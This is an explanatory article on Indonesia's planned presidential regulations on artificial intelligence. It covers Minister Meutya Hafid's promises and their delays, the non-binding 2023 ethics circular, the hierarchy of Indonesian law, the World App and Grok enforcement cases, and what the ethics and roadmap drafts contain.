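# Meutya Hafid on a presidential regulation for artificial intelligence in Indonesia

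## The minister, the 2023 ethics circular and the forms of Indonesian law

Indonesia has no law specifically on artificial intelligence. Its general guidance is a December 2023 ministerial circular on AI ethics, which is not legally binding. Meutya Hafid, the Minister of Communication and Digital Affairs, has said since January 2025 that binding rules will replace it. Her ministry is drafting them as presidential regulations, which the president issues without a vote in parliament. How much they would change depends on what a circular and a presidential regulation can each do under Indonesian law, and on how far existing statutes already cover AI.

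### Meutya Hafid and her ministry

Meutya Hafid, born in Bandung in 1978, became known as a newscaster and reporter for the channel Metro TV. In February 2005 gunmen in Iraq held her and her cameraman hostage for about a week. She entered the House of Representatives (DPR) in August 2010 for the Golkar party. From October 2019 to October 2024 she chaired its Commission I, which covers defence, foreign affairs, communications and intelligence, and which oversaw the ministry she now runs. She became minister on 21 October 2024 under President Prabowo Subianto, succeeding Budi Arie Setiadi, who had issued the circular. A photograph accompanying Ghifari's *Government vows to complete AI regulation in three months* (2025), a Jakarta Post article, shows the two signing a draft revision of the Electronic Information and Transactions Law (the ITE Law), Indonesia's main statute on online activity,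 in November 2023. The revision gave the government a power over digital services that a ministry official soon named as a fallback for AI ethics.

The ministry, Komdigi for short, was called Kominfo until October 2024. It makes policy for telecommunications and digital services, handles public information and blocks unlawful content online. Nezar Patria, deputy minister under both Budi Arie and Meutya Hafid, leads its work on AI regulation.

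### Which rules bind, and which can punish

Law 12 of 2011 on the making of legislation ranks the forms of Indonesian law. The 1945 Constitution and the decrees of the People's Consultative Assembly are at the top. The forms relevant to AI rank below them, and the 2023 ethics circular is not part of the ranking.

| Form | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Sanctions it may carry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
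| Law | The DPR and the president jointly | Everyone within its scope | Criminal and administrative |
| Government regulation | The president, to carry out a law | Everyone within its scope | Administrative |
| Presidential regulation (Perpres) | The president, to carry out a higher rule or exercise executive power | Government bodies, and the public where its terms cover them | Administrative |
| Ministerial regulation | A minister, on the order of a higher rule or within the ministry's own authority | People and firms in the ministry's field | Administrative, within the limits of higher rules |
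| Circular | A minister or other head of office | Guides its addressees, with no general legal force | None |

The ranked list in Law 12 omits ministerial regulations. It goes from the Perpres directly to provincial, regency and city regulations. A separate article recognises ministerial regulations as binding if a higher rule calls for them or the minister has authority over the matter. In practice they have to conform to a Perpres.

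The rule is stricter for criminal penalties, which Article 15 of Law 12 allows only in laws and in the regulations of provinces, regencies and cities. The amendments of 2019 and 2022 did not change that article. Under Law 1 of 2026, as quoted by JDIH Kabupaten Karawang, a regency's legal documentation service, a regional regulation may now carry at most a category III fine (Rp50 million) and no longer a jail term.

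So a Perpres on AI could not create a crime, but it could back duties on AI companies with administrative sanctions. President Joko Widodo's Perpres 14 of 2021 on Covid-19 vaccination, for example, allowed officials to fine people who refused the vaccine, or to withhold social aid and government services from them. Sanctions in an AI Perpres would have a stronger legal basis where a law already provides for them.

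The 2023 ethics circular contains no sanctions and stands outside the hierarchy of Indonesian laws, according to *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial*, a reply to a student's questions by Ary Fitria Nandini, a legislative drafter in Komdigi's Legal Bureau. Nandini classes it as official correspondence under a 2021 national archives regulation. The ministry chose a circular because it wanted to fill a gap quickly while the slower work of legislation went on. Nandini calls this kind of soft law a "regulatory shock absorber". Nandini also confirms that two draft Perpres are in preparation, one on AI ethics and one on a national AI roadmap for 2026–2029, and that the ministry has no plan to amend the ITE Law for AI.

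### What the circular contains

Budi Arie signed Circular Letter 9 of 2023 on 19 December 2023. Its three parts cover ethical values, their implementation, and responsibilities (Susanto, 2023, *Indonesia Regulates the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Digital Industry*).

The circular is addressed to three groups, according to *The Resurgence of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a client note from the Jakarta law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners. The first is businesses registered under code 62015, the official category for AI-based programming. The other two are public and private electronic system operators, the state bodies and companies that run websites, apps and other online services. The private operators are a very large group. Budi Arie told reporters that foreign platforms such as Meta and Google should also heed the circular while they operate in Indonesia, according to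 Djawanews' *Resmi Kominfo Terbitkan Surat Edaran Etika Kecerdasan Buatan*.

The trade magazine InfoKomputer reproduced the text. The nine values are, in paraphrase:

1. Inclusivity: AI work needs to take account of equality, justice and peace, for the common good.
2. Humanity: it needs to respect human rights, social relations, and people's beliefs and opinions.
3. Security: it needs to keep users and their data safe and put users' rights first, so that nobody suffers harm.
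4. Accessibility: it does not discriminate, and every user has the same right to use AI-based services.
5. Transparency: it needs to rest on openness about the data used, to prevent misuse. Businesses and operators may give entitled users access to information on how they manage data when developing AI.
6. Credibility and accountability: information that AI produces must be trustworthy, and someone must be able to answer for it, when it goes out to the public.
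7. Personal data protection: AI work must ensure the protection that legislation provides.
8. Sustainable development and environment: it weighs the effects on people, the environment and other living things.
9. Intellectual property: it follows the principles of intellectual property protection in existing legislation.

The circular uses *perlu* ("needs to") in several of its values and the firmer *harus* ("must") in the sixth and seventh. For the one concrete step under transparency, giving users access to information, it uses the weakest verb, *dapat* ("may").

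The circular's part on implementation is looser. AI work should follow ethics and the applicable codes of conduct, programming should support human activity, and developers should help to educate the public. The government, operators and users are all responsible for supervision. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners summarise this as one key requirement, that companies doing AI programming adopt and apply internal ethics guidelines. But a 2021 ministerial regulation had already obliged firms under code 62015 to write an internal policy on data and AI ethics, so on this point the circular was softer than the existing rule for those firms.

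Seven responsibilities follow. From these, Deradjat, Timur and colleagues (2025), in *TMT 2025*, a legal guide, pick out three ways for businesses to honour their duties:

- They keep AI from acting as a policy-maker or decision-maker on matters that affect humanity.
- Developers give out information about the technology they are building, to prevent harm and loss.
- They attend to risk management and crisis management during development.

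The other four are protecting the public (especially its data), preventing racism and other harmful acts, using AI for innovation and problem-solving, and complying with regulatory obligations on AI. Lawyers read the point about decision-makers in different ways. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners take it to mean that AI must not be the *sole* determinant of a decision. The Indonesian text has no word for "sole". Read literally, it would bar AI from making any decision in "matters of humanity", a term the circular does not define. A bank or a hospital could not tell whether a model may reject an application if a clerk signs off. This ambiguity may be tolerable in guidance, but a binding rule would have to resolve it.

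The circular adds nothing new where it deals with existing law. Its values on personal data and intellectual property refer to legislation already in force, and its supervision clause concerns misuse that breaks such legislation. On intellectual property, however, Assegaf Hamzah & Partners found no clear Indonesian regulation, as of January 2024, on using other people's works as training data or on who is the author or owner of what an AI system generates.

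### Budi Arie Setiadi's promise

Before deciding what form the ethics guidelines would take, Budi Arie called them "just a starter" and said the level of regulation would change with need (Tempo, *Kominfo Ministry to Launch Ethical Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). At the launch on 22 December, he said, "This SE is not legally binding, because it is ethical" (SE is the Indonesian abbreviation for a circular). He explained that violations would fall under existing laws, including the ITE Law and the data protection law. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners, by contrast, describes a circular as binding on its specific addressees, though the firm also reports that the ministry admits it has no real enforcement power under this one.

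At the same press conference, Budi Arie promised binding rules. According to VOI's *After The SE, Kominfo Working On AI Regulations That Are Legally Binding*, he called the circular a bridge to "a more comprehensive law". The ministry would put a bill on the national legislative programme and discuss it with the DPR once the 2024 election had produced a new parliament. A month later, Nezar Patria spoke instead of a ministerial regulation on AI governance. The ministry has since moved to the Perpres, which ranks below a law and above a ministerial regulation. Of the three forms, a law was the only one that needed parliament's consent and the only one that could have carried new criminal penalties.

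Nezar also claimed that the circular could indirectly affect sentencing. In January 2024, he said that a company in court over an AI case could expect a milder sentence if it had followed the ethical values and a harsher one if it had violated them (InfoKomputer, 2024). This is plausible, since judges consider conduct when they set a penalty. But no rule requires them to consult a circular, and the argument applies only if a prosecutor can charge the company with an offence under another law.

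### A worked case: the company that will not explain its data

An online marketplace might train a recommendation model on its customers' purchases, then refuse to answer when a customer asks what data went into the model.

Under the circular alone, the ministry can write to the company, invite it to a meeting or criticise it in public. The ministry cannot fine the company or order it to do anything. The company could even argue that it has not breached the circular, because operators only "may" give such access. The opening words of the same value, on openness about data, support the opposite reading, but no court or agency is responsible for deciding which reading is correct.

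The data protection law, Law 27 of 2022, gives the state far more power here, because purchase histories tied to customers are personal data. Companies must process such data transparently, tell people the purpose, and give them access to their own records on request. If a company breaches these duties, the state can issue a written warning, suspend the processing, have the data deleted, or fine the company up to 2 per cent of its annual revenue. These duties cover only personal data, so if the marketplace had trained its model on product photographs and stock figures, the customer would have no claim under this law, however secretive the company was.

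The ITE Law offers a more roundabout route. In January 2024 Assegaf Hamzah & Partners reported a senior ministry official's view that the ministry could use Article 40A against companies that disregard the AI ethics requirements. Republik Indonesia (2024) added that article to the ITE Law in the revision that Meutya Hafid's commission had handled. It works in steps:

- The government has a duty to promote a digital ecosystem that is fair, accountable, safe and innovative.
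- To fulfil that duty it may order an operator to adjust its system or take a particular action. The official explanatory note gives examples, such as adding or restricting a feature, or banning one within Indonesia.
- The operator must obey. If it does not, it faces a written warning, a fine, a temporary suspension or the cutting of access to its service.

The ministry could thus order the marketplace to add a page explaining its use of data, and punish it for refusing. The offence would be disobeying the order, and the circular would at most be the reason for giving it. It is less clear whether the order would survive a challenge. Transparency is not one of the four aims, though accountability comes close, and the explanatory note is mostly about equal business opportunity, service quality, consumer choice and a sense of safety. The law firm thinks the wording is deliberately broad. That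 helps the ministry but leaves companies unsure what they might have to do, and the article leaves the details to a government regulation.

Criminal law applies only if the company lies to the customer, not if it merely refuses to answer. Suppose it falsely tells customers that it never uses their purchase records, and they lose money as a result. Article 28(1) of the ITE Law prohibits spreading false or misleading information that causes material loss to consumers in electronic transactions. Deradjat and colleagues apply the same provision to deepfakes. Under the 2024 text, an intentional breach carries up to six years in prison and a fine of up to Rp1 billion. These penalties may have changed, because Republik Indonesia's *UU No 1 Tahun 2026* (2026) has since adjusted criminal penalties across many statutes.

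In the meantime, ministerial regulations have introduced some binding duties specific to AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in an overview covering rules up to June 2026, still classes the circular as nonbinding interim guidance but describes two binding regulations. Since October 2025, Komdigi's Regulation 15 of 2025 has required AI programming firms to keep internal policies on data and AI ethics and to report to the ministry every year. Since June 2026, Trade Regulation 19 of 2026 has required online sellers to tell consumers when AI has generated or recommended what they see, and platforms to offer a way to complain about AI recommendations or have them corrected. The marketplace in the example would have to label its recommendations, but it could do so without disclosing what data trained the model.

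## The case for binding rules and the repeated delays

In January 2025 Meutya Hafid gave her ministry three months to produce an AI regulation. Almost two years later, no one has reported that President Prabowo has signed one.

| Date | Speaker | Promised date | Legal form | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 December 2024 | Meutya Hafid | None | None | She set a deadline six weeks later |
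| 13 January 2025 | Meutya Hafid | Within three months | "A regulation" | Nothing by mid-April |
| 16 July 2025 | Nezar Patria | None | Perpres, plus a roadmap | Drafting and consultation went on into September |
| 7 August 2025 | Nezar Patria | End of September 2025 | Perpres, plus a roadmap | Legal review had yet to begin on 25 September |
| 23 October 2025 | Meutya Hafid | Early 2026 | Perpres on the roadmap | Missed |
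| 11 June 2026 | Meutya Hafid | None | Umbrella Perpres, in two drafts | Both drafts were at the State Secretariat by late June |
| 28 July 2026 | Nezar Patria | None | Perpres, then a law | No reported signature by mid-November |

### From a three-month promise to an unsigned draft

In December 2024, at an event called AI for Indonesia, the minister was still arguing that stricter AI rules should wait until the public and the country's infrastructure were ready. She said a circular covered AI ethics for the time being. According to VOI's *Not Yet Making Strict Regulations, Komdigi Admits Indonesia Lacks AI Supporting Infrastructure*, she thought the existing circular would make the stricter rules easy to write.

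By 13 January 2025, Meutya had stopped waiting. "We are indeed planning to elevate it to the level of a regulation," she said of the circular in ANTARA's *Ministry to draft AI regulation within three months*, adding that Nezar Patria would draft it. She did not say what legal form it would take. The three-month timetable was conceivable for a ministerial regulation, the form Nezar had mentioned a year earlier, but it was never realistic for a presidential regulation (Perpres), which has to get through the other ministries, the Law Ministry and the State Secretariat (the president's administrative office) before it reaches the president.

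The ministry announced the Perpres on 16 July 2025, according to the tracking database Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced completion of drafting* (2026). Nezar said in VOI's *Komdigi Prepares Presidential Decree For More Binding AI Regulations* that he chose a Perpres because it can apply to all government institutions. The president can give orders to ministries that Komdigi has no power to direct, such as the health ministry.

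Drafting then moved quickly for a few weeks. Nezar counted 21 meetings in almost six weeks, some with 300 to 350 people, and seven working groups drawn from ministries and agencies. VOI's *Draft Roadmap And Perpres AI Completed, Expected To Be Completed* (2025) reported that he expected the roadmap and the Perpres to be finished together at the end of September. By 25 September, the ministry hoped only to begin harmonisation by the end of the month, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia's AI regulation set for harmonization in late September* (2025). Harmonisation is the stage at which officials check a draft against other rules.

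*AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move* (Juwita, 2025) reports that Meutya Hafid herself moved the date in October, saying the Perpres on the roadmap would come in early 2026, God willing. The ministry had finished the draft in August and sent it to the State Secretariat, and the Law Ministry was reviewing it. She said one of the main debates during drafting was over which aspects of AI to regulate first, and the government had settled on ethics, safety and security.

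She also told government institutions to wait until they had internal rules: "We do not recommend using AI before such regulations are issued." Taken literally, this advice would have kept AI out of much of the government until the rules were issued. It was also hard to reconcile with the government's own plans. Juwita describes a white paper that lists eight "quick win" projects for the government to carry out within five years. Among them are AI tools for overseeing the free meals programme and forecasting crop yields.

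The government issued no Perpres in early 2026. In late June, Juwita's *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (2026) reported that the ministry had submitted both drafts, on ethics and on the roadmap, to the State Secretariat. The minister had already placed the roadmap draft there eight months earlier, so it had presumably gone back for more work. MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026) reported that Nezar said on 28 July that the text had completed inter-ministerial review and was awaiting the president's approval. MLex and Digital Policy Alert both describe a single regulation covering the roadmap and ethics. That may be loose wording, or the government may have merged the two drafts.

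Later evidence suggests indirectly that the text was still unsigned. According to the headline of CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026), the ministry was still preparing regulation on 12 November, in response to attacks by AI agents. *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* (Putra, 2026) reports that five days later Dave Laksono, a deputy chair of parliament's Commission I, told colleagues that Indonesia still had no such rules. Neither report is conclusive, because the headline may concern separate rules on cybersecurity, and Laksono was asking for a law, so he may have meant only that no law existed. But the government publishes every Perpres in the State Gazette, and after so many announcements the ministry would hardly have kept quiet about this one.

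### The argument of June 2026

Meutya Hafid set out her reasons for wanting specifically Indonesian AI rules at the BRAVO 500 Summit in Jakarta on 11 June 2026. As ANTARA (2026) reported the speech, it had three premises:

1. Some 230 million people in Indonesia are online, so the country "must have its own regulations regarding AI".
2. Every AI innovation introduced in Indonesia must be legally accountable.
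3. The government had to block World App in 2025 for misusing biometric data. The case shows how much the public needs the state to provide a clear legal framework.

Her conclusion was a broad Perpres, under which each sector would write its own rules.

The first premise, about scale, is a good reason to care about AI, but it doesn't help much in choosing a legal instrument, since the ITE Law and the data protection law already cover the same 230 million people. The second premise is hard to disagree with, and the 2023 circular clearly fails to meet it. But companies that use AI already answer to other laws when they mishandle personal data or mislead consumers. Accountability therefore requires new rules only where those laws leave a gap, and the argument depends on the World App case revealing one.

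CNN Indonesia's *Menkomdigi Bertemu 'Bapak AI' Dunia, Ini yang Dibahas* (2026), published the day after the speech, reports that Meutya recounted a meeting with the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and stressed regulation as a way to mitigate risk. This is a different argument from accountability, which mostly matters after someone has suffered harm. Mitigating risk means acting beforehand, which existing Indonesian law does less of.

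### World App and the rules that stopped it

World App belongs to Tools for Humanity, the US company behind the Worldcoin cryptocurrency project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. People who let the company scan their irises received tokens worth about Rp800,000 (roughly 50 US dollars), according to the Indonesian National Police's *Indonesia Suspends Worldcoin, World ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025). Meutya Hafid said in her speech that the government was surprised by how many people took part.

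On 4 May 2025, after public complaints, Komdigi froze Worldcoin's registration as an electronic system operator. One local company involved, PT Terang Bulan Abadi, had never registered. The service was running on the certificate of another, PT Sandina Abadi Nusantara, according to Infobanknews' *Komdigi Suspends Worldcoin License Two Companies Called for Clarification* (2025). The ministry relied on a 2019 government regulation on electronic systems and a 2021 ministerial regulation, according to BeInCrypto's *Indonesia Suspends Worldcoin WorldID Over Data Violations*. The 2021 regulation amends the registration rules for private operators.

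On 16 June 2025, following a technical audit, the ministry decided to keep the suspension. Alexander Sabar, the director general in charge of digital oversight, said that the company and its local partner had not brought their documents, systems and operations fully into line with the data protection law, and had also failed to meet basic registration duties. Investortrust's *Sanctions Remain, Indonesia Blocks World App Over Ongoing Privacy Breaches* (2025) lists the orders that came with the decision:

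- Stop all scanning and processing of iris data in Indonesia, including data the company had already hashed (turned into a scrambled code).
- Permanently delete Indonesians' iris codes, along with the encrypted identifiers on their devices.
- Overhaul data governance and security.
- Change procedures so that the company processes no children's data in future.

The company's executives had maintained that its practices met global privacy standards.

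All of these rules predate the AI Perpres and none is specifically about AI, but they were enough to shut the service down and order the deletion of the data. World App is also an odd example of an AI harm, because it is an identity and cryptocurrency product and the harm lay in collecting the scans. The harm would have been the same if the company had stored the scans and never run a model on them.

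The minister's example supports requiring approval before launch only if the rule comes with better checking. The ministry stepped in only after large numbers of people had their irises scanned, and such a rule might have prevented that. But operators already have to register before they launch, and this service got around the requirement by using another company's certificate. A new AI rule with equally weak checking would fail in the same way.

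Sabar's remarks about ethics give her a better defence. He said the ministry had received reports that the company targeted children and teenagers, elderly people, people with disabilities, people with low digital literacy and people in remote areas. The data protection law has special provisions for the data of children and people with disabilities, but none for people who don't understand what an iris code is and need the money. A rule against buying biometric data from such people might be a good idea, but it would belong in data protection law because the problem is the same with or without AI.

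In January 2026 the ministry temporarily cut access to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to produce and spread pornographic content. *Urgensi Pengaturan Peta Jalan Artificial Intelligence di Indonesia*, a briefing from parliament's research service, describes the case (Budiman, 2026). Here the harm did come from AI, but the ministry was again able to act without an AI regulation.

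Budiman also points out that the copyright status of AI-generated works is unsettled and that the Copyright Law doesn't make clear who is legally responsible for them. A Perpres cannot amend a law, which limits the minister's plan. Budiman accepts this, describing the roadmap as a way to apply existing laws consistently rather than replace them.

The best case for the Perpres is probably that it could add duties missing from existing laws, such as testing a system before release or disclosing non-personal training data, though World App is not an example of such a gap.

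### What "binding" adds when penalties are limited

Juwita wrote in October 2025 that the Perpres will contain no penalties because only laws can impose legal sanctions. The Covid-19 vaccination Perpres showed that this is too strong as a general rule, but the draft may well contain no penalties. Heru Sutadi, who directs the Indonesian ICT Institute, told her that penalties for misusing AI could come only from existing laws such as the ITE Law and the data protection law. He concluded that Indonesia should ideally have a dedicated AI law.

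Hammam Riza draws the opposite conclusion from the same existing laws. He chairs KORIKA, a body that brings together AI research and industry and played an important part in drafting the Perpres. "We should not be in a hurry to talk about hard law," he said at KORIKA's AI summit in September 2025, according to VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations, CORIKA Asks For Sanctions Approach* (2025). He wanted the government to make full use of the rules it already had before writing new sanctions, and he worried that the new rules would burden innovation.

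The World App case partly supports Riza's advice, because existing rules and sanctions were enough to deal with it. But his advice assumes that someone can enforce those rules, which is only partly true for data protection. The 2022 law requires a supervisory body, which the government was still setting up in July 2026. That month, Nezar expected a separate Perpres on data protection within two months, according to RRI's *Indonesia Finalizes AI Roadmap and Data Protection Regulation* (2026). Heru had warned in 2025 that AI oversight would suffer if the AI regulation came out before the data protection rules were ready. For a case like World App, the lack of a data protection authority probably matters more than the lack of an AI Perpres.

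A Perpres without penalties would still do more than the circular. The clearest gain is that the president could use it to order ministries to write AI rules for their sectors. It is uncertain whether the text does this. In October 2025, Juwita reported the minister as saying that ministries would have to draft their own guidelines, but by June 2026 the minister was saying only that Komdigi would "welcome" such rules.

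A Perpres would affect private disputes too. Article 1365 of the Civil Code lets people claim damages for unlawful acts, and a company that breached a duty in a Perpres would be much more vulnerable to such a claim than one that ignored a circular. The ministry would also have a stronger legal basis for an order under Article 40A of the ITE Law. The online marketplace that refused to explain its training data could no longer reply that disclosure was optional.

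If the drafters copy the circular's "may" into a Perpres, the regulation will outrank the circular but still oblige nobody to do anything.

### A presidential regulation first, or a law

The ministry once considered something stronger than a Perpres. In July 2025 R. Wijaya Kusumawardhana, an expert staff member, said the AI rules would be a Perpres "or a higher-level regulation". He pointed to the rules on protecting children online, which were also planned as a Perpres. After consultations at the presidential level, the government issued them as Government Regulation 17 of 2025 to give them stronger legal standing and broader coverage (ANTARA's *Legislative review of draft AI regulation likely by Aug* (2025)). The same route is harder for AI because a government regulation has to carry out a law. The 2024 revision of the ITE Law called for a government regulation on child protection, but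 no law has a comparable clause on AI.

The real alternative is a new law, which could create crimes, settle the copyright question and give a regulator the power to fine. It would also last longer, since any later president can revoke a Perpres unilaterally. The Perpres was supposed to be faster, but the January 2025 promise is now more than a year and a half overdue, and there has been no parliamentary debate despite the wait. *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026), a September editorial in The Jakarta Post, called relying solely on executive orders and decrees "fundamentally insufficient" for a technology this consequential.

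Komdigi now wants both a Perpres and an AI law. Nandini had earlier left a student's question about a new AI law unanswered. In July 2026 Nezar announced that a comprehensive AI law would follow the Perpres, in effect returning to Budi Arie Setiadi's promise of 2023. According to MLex, the Perpres would serve as the initial framework, and the government would then draft a law that fits with the data protection law, the ITE Law and planned cybersecurity legislation.

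Parliament may not wait for the president to act. On 17 November 2026 Commission I, which Meutya Hafid chaired until 2024, proposed an AI bill for the 2027 national legislative programme, the list of bills parliament plans to take up. Putra reports that Laksono called the need for a law urgent and said Indonesia was falling behind countries with detailed AI rules, including Malaysia and Singapore. Singapore is a doubtful example, since its best-known AI governance framework is voluntary.

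The proposal is tentative. Laksono said the bill could go on the medium-term list if the short-term one was not possible. His commission, which is still working on bills on cybersecurity and broadcasting, left the Legislation Body, the parliamentary committee that compiles the programme, to judge the proposal's urgency. That committee's chair, Bob Hasan, said the main condition for the short-term list was an academic draft, the study that explains why a bill is needed and what it should contain. Without one, he said, the bill belongs on the medium-term list.

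## What the regulation would cover and what it leaves to each sector

Komdigi intends to write only the general rules for AI in Indonesia. In her June 2026 speech, ANTARA reported, Meutya Hafid said the ministry was "not in a position to regulate the entire sector". It had prepared "a broad umbrella regulation", and she welcomed further rules from each sector "depending on their respective interests". Under this design, the health ministry, for example, would decide what a hospital must do before it uses software to read X-rays.

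She said the framework would give priority to ten sectors, chosen to fit Astacita, President Prabowo's development programme:

1. Food security
2. Health
3. Education
4. Economics and finance
5. Bureaucratic reform
6. Politics, law and security
7. Energy and the environment
8. Housing
9. Transport and infrastructure
10. Arts and the creative economy

This looks more like a plan for using AI than a list of places where it could do harm. The OECD's database of AI policies has an entry on the document behind the roadmap, *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026). It names five areas where AI should bring visible results: food and agriculture, health, education, the economy and finance, and public administration. All five reappear among the minister's ten. In July 2025 Nezar Patria had described something more restrictive, a Perpres focused on ethics and on limits to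 AI use in sectors such as education, health, agriculture and transport, according to VOI's *Government Prepares AI Presidential Decree, What Will Be Regulated?*

Employment is not among the ten sectors on the minister's list, although the January 2026 version of the ethics draft names it as a sensitive area, according to a summary on Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' client notes. The manpower ministry could still write rules for software that screens job applicants, but the list gives it no added reason to do so.

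### Two drafts

Edwin Hidayat Abdullah, Komdigi's director general of digital ecosystems, said in September 2025 that the draft roadmap was about fostering innovation and the ethics draft was about sustainability and community, according to VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations* (2025).

The drafters debated which issues to put first and settled on ethics, safety and security. Juwita reported in October 2025 that they also argued over how government institutions should turn broad policy into concrete rules within their own mandates. The umbrella design leaves most of that to the institutions.

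The government has probably not merged the drafts, although some reports treat them as one text. On 17 July 2026 CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026) combined the roadmap and the ethics rules in one summary line, and MLex's account of Nezar's remarks on 28 July describes a single regulation. But the next day the creative economy minister, Teuku Riefky Harsya, said Komdigi was finalising two presidential regulations, according to Antara News' *Indonesia drafts AI guidelines for creative economy sectors* (2026). Gunadi, Timur and Miyata's *Indonesia* (2026), an August guide to the country's AI law, also treats the drafts separately. At the end of October Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026) still listed a roadmap and ethics guidelines as separate work. None of these reports mentions a merger, and loose wording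 is enough to explain the CNN Indonesia and MLex accounts.

Because there are two texts, the president could sign one before the other. If he signed the roadmap first, ministries would have instructions to adopt AI while the 2023 circular was still the only general ethics guidance.

### The ethics draft

Fitrianggraeni and Putri, of the law firm Anggraeni and Partners, say the ethics draft is meant to strengthen and formalise the values in the 2023 circular and to make clear who is responsible for what. Nandini, at Komdigi's Legal Bureau, says the draft is needed because Indonesia has no national and systematic ethics guidelines for AI, which suggests that the circular does not fill that role.

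All nine of the circular's values survive in the draft, according to Makarim & Taira S.'s *Limiting the Unlimited* (2026), a law firm's client note. The draft expressly requires the parties it covers to follow them, and an attachment explains each one. Businesses must also adopt safeguards that deal, at a minimum, with eight matters:

- benefit and protection for people, the environment and the state
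- avoiding harm and misuse
- transparency and accountability
- fairness and proportionality
- inclusivity and diversity
- security, through reliable systems and technical competence
- respect for intellectual property and culture
- governance and human control

Much of this repeats the nine values. The most important addition is human control. Gunadi and colleagues point out that the circular does not list it as a separate value, and they expect the Perpres to adopt the measures in Komdigi's non-binding 2025 ethics guidelines. Under those guidelines, an AI system may not make the final decision on its own in matters that significantly affect people's rights, life or well-being.

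That would do much to clarify the circular's rule against AI as a decision-maker in "matters of humanity". A model could make recommendations, but a person would have to make the decision. The guidelines call for "meaningful" oversight, which suggests that a clerk could not simply approve every recommendation without reading it, but someone would still have to specify how much review is enough.

The 2025 guidelines also define AI better than the circular does. The circular describes AI as programming that carries out "accurate data processing and/or analysis", which covers a spreadsheet and, read strictly, excludes a chatbot that gives false answers. The guidelines describe systems that work autonomously or semi-autonomously towards an objective and produce predictions, recommendations, synthetic content or decisions. If the Perpres adopts this wording, sector regulators will at least share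 a definition of AI when they write their rules.

The draft also follows the supply chain more closely than the circular, which addresses AI programming firms and operators of electronic systems. Makarim & Taira S. list four kinds of business, which the draft groups together as "sectoral actors":

- Data providers supply data to train, test or validate models.
- AI developers design a model, carry out its initial training or substantially modify it.
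- AI system providers give others access to models and the infrastructure behind them, or build AI into products and platforms.
- AI system operators run a system in a particular setting, such as a factory or a public service.

Mondaq's summary of the 27 January 2026 version lists "sector actors" as a fifth kind of business. The final text should make this clear, because a company that fits none of the other four needs to know whether the regulation covers it. The draft also applies to users, to other parties such as parent companies and industry associations, and to central and regional state institutions, including courts and legislatures.

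The sectors would do much of the supervision. Businesses would assess their own systems. Ministries and other institutions would report regularly on their sectors and receive complaints, which they could pass on to the company concerned. Article 9 also provides for an integrated monitoring system but leaves its technical details open. Article 10 exempts sensitive defence and security uses, as well as non-commercial research and testing, from all this monitoring.

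Makarim & Taira S. found no express sanctions in the early 2026 draft, which supports Juwita's prediction about penalties. Officials may have changed the draft since then.

### The roadmap draft

The draft roadmap covers 2026–2029 and is mainly a plan for government. It updates the 2020 national AI strategy, which, as Nandini explains, generative AI has made outdated. That strategy was supposed to become a presidential regulation (Perpres), but Gunadi and colleagues report no significant progress on that.

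Article 9 of this draft creates a National AI Coordination Task Force. Although Meutya says she cannot regulate every sector, she would chair the task force as communications minister. According to Fitrianggraeni and Putri, it would monitor and evaluate the roadmap, align technical standards and prevent institutions from issuing overlapping rules. Other ministries, academics, industry associations and civil society groups would take part.

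The draft also provides for a "sovereign AI fund", run mainly by the state wealth fund Danantara, and would require strategic investors to include plans for developing local talent. A fast-track programme covers tools for predicting food prices, screening for tuberculosis and detecting hoaxes.

The largest programme in the draft is President Prabowo's free meals scheme, which costs $15 billion. Reuters' *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programmes* (2026) describes plans to use AI to design regional menus, monitor kitchen hygiene, forecast food demand and detect irregularities. The system would also combine health data to give early warning of emergencies.

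These uses address failures in the programme. Tens of thousands of children suffered food poisoning in 2025, and the head of the programme was dismissed and arrested in June 2026. AI could help inspectors decide which kitchens to visit first, but they would still have to visit them and close the bad ones. Derwin Suhartono, a professor of AI at Bina Nusantara University, told Reuters that a structured roadmap could help the government use AI in its programmes, but that so far "it's all rhetoric" in terms of execution.

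The scheme also shows why the two drafts should be used together. The warning system would probably use children's health records, and the ethics draft lists both health data and children's data as sensitive. The roadmap calls for agencies to build such systems from 2026, while the ethics draft gives them two years to prepare to implement it. An agency could therefore follow both timetables and still deploy the system before its safeguards were ready.

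The government hopes AI will lift GDP by 12 per cent, or $366 billion, by 2030. The drafters probably took the dollar figure from the consultancy Kearney, whose 2023 projection, cited in ABNR's *Building trust in the algorithm* (2026), is the same. Juwita reports a much lower estimate of up to $140 billion by 2030, from a 2025 study by the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison and the advisory firm Twimbit. Both are forecasts of what AI adoption could add to the economy, not of what the Perpres would add.

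### A worked case: a bank's credit-scoring system

Suppose a bank buys a model that scores loan applicants, and the vendor trained it on repayment records and on purchase data from an online marketplace. The ethics draft would give duties to the bank as an AI system operator, to the vendor as a developer and system provider, and to the marketplace as a data provider.

Banks already have AI guidance from their supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (OJK). OJK issued it on 29 April 2025 and calls it a minimum benchmark, according to Morrison Foerster. The table compares the two texts, based on accounts by Makarim & Taira S., Mondaq and ABNR.

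| | Ethics draft | OJK guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | Binding once signed, without sanctions of its own | Guidance that serves as a minimum reference |
| Whom it addresses | The bank, the vendor and the data provider | Banks |
| Credit scoring | Named as a high-risk use | The bank classifies its systems in line with the EU's AI Act |
| Role of people | Human control is a minimum safeguard | People can intervene throughout the process |
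| Checks | Self-assessment, complaints and sector reports | Risk management at every stage of a system's life |

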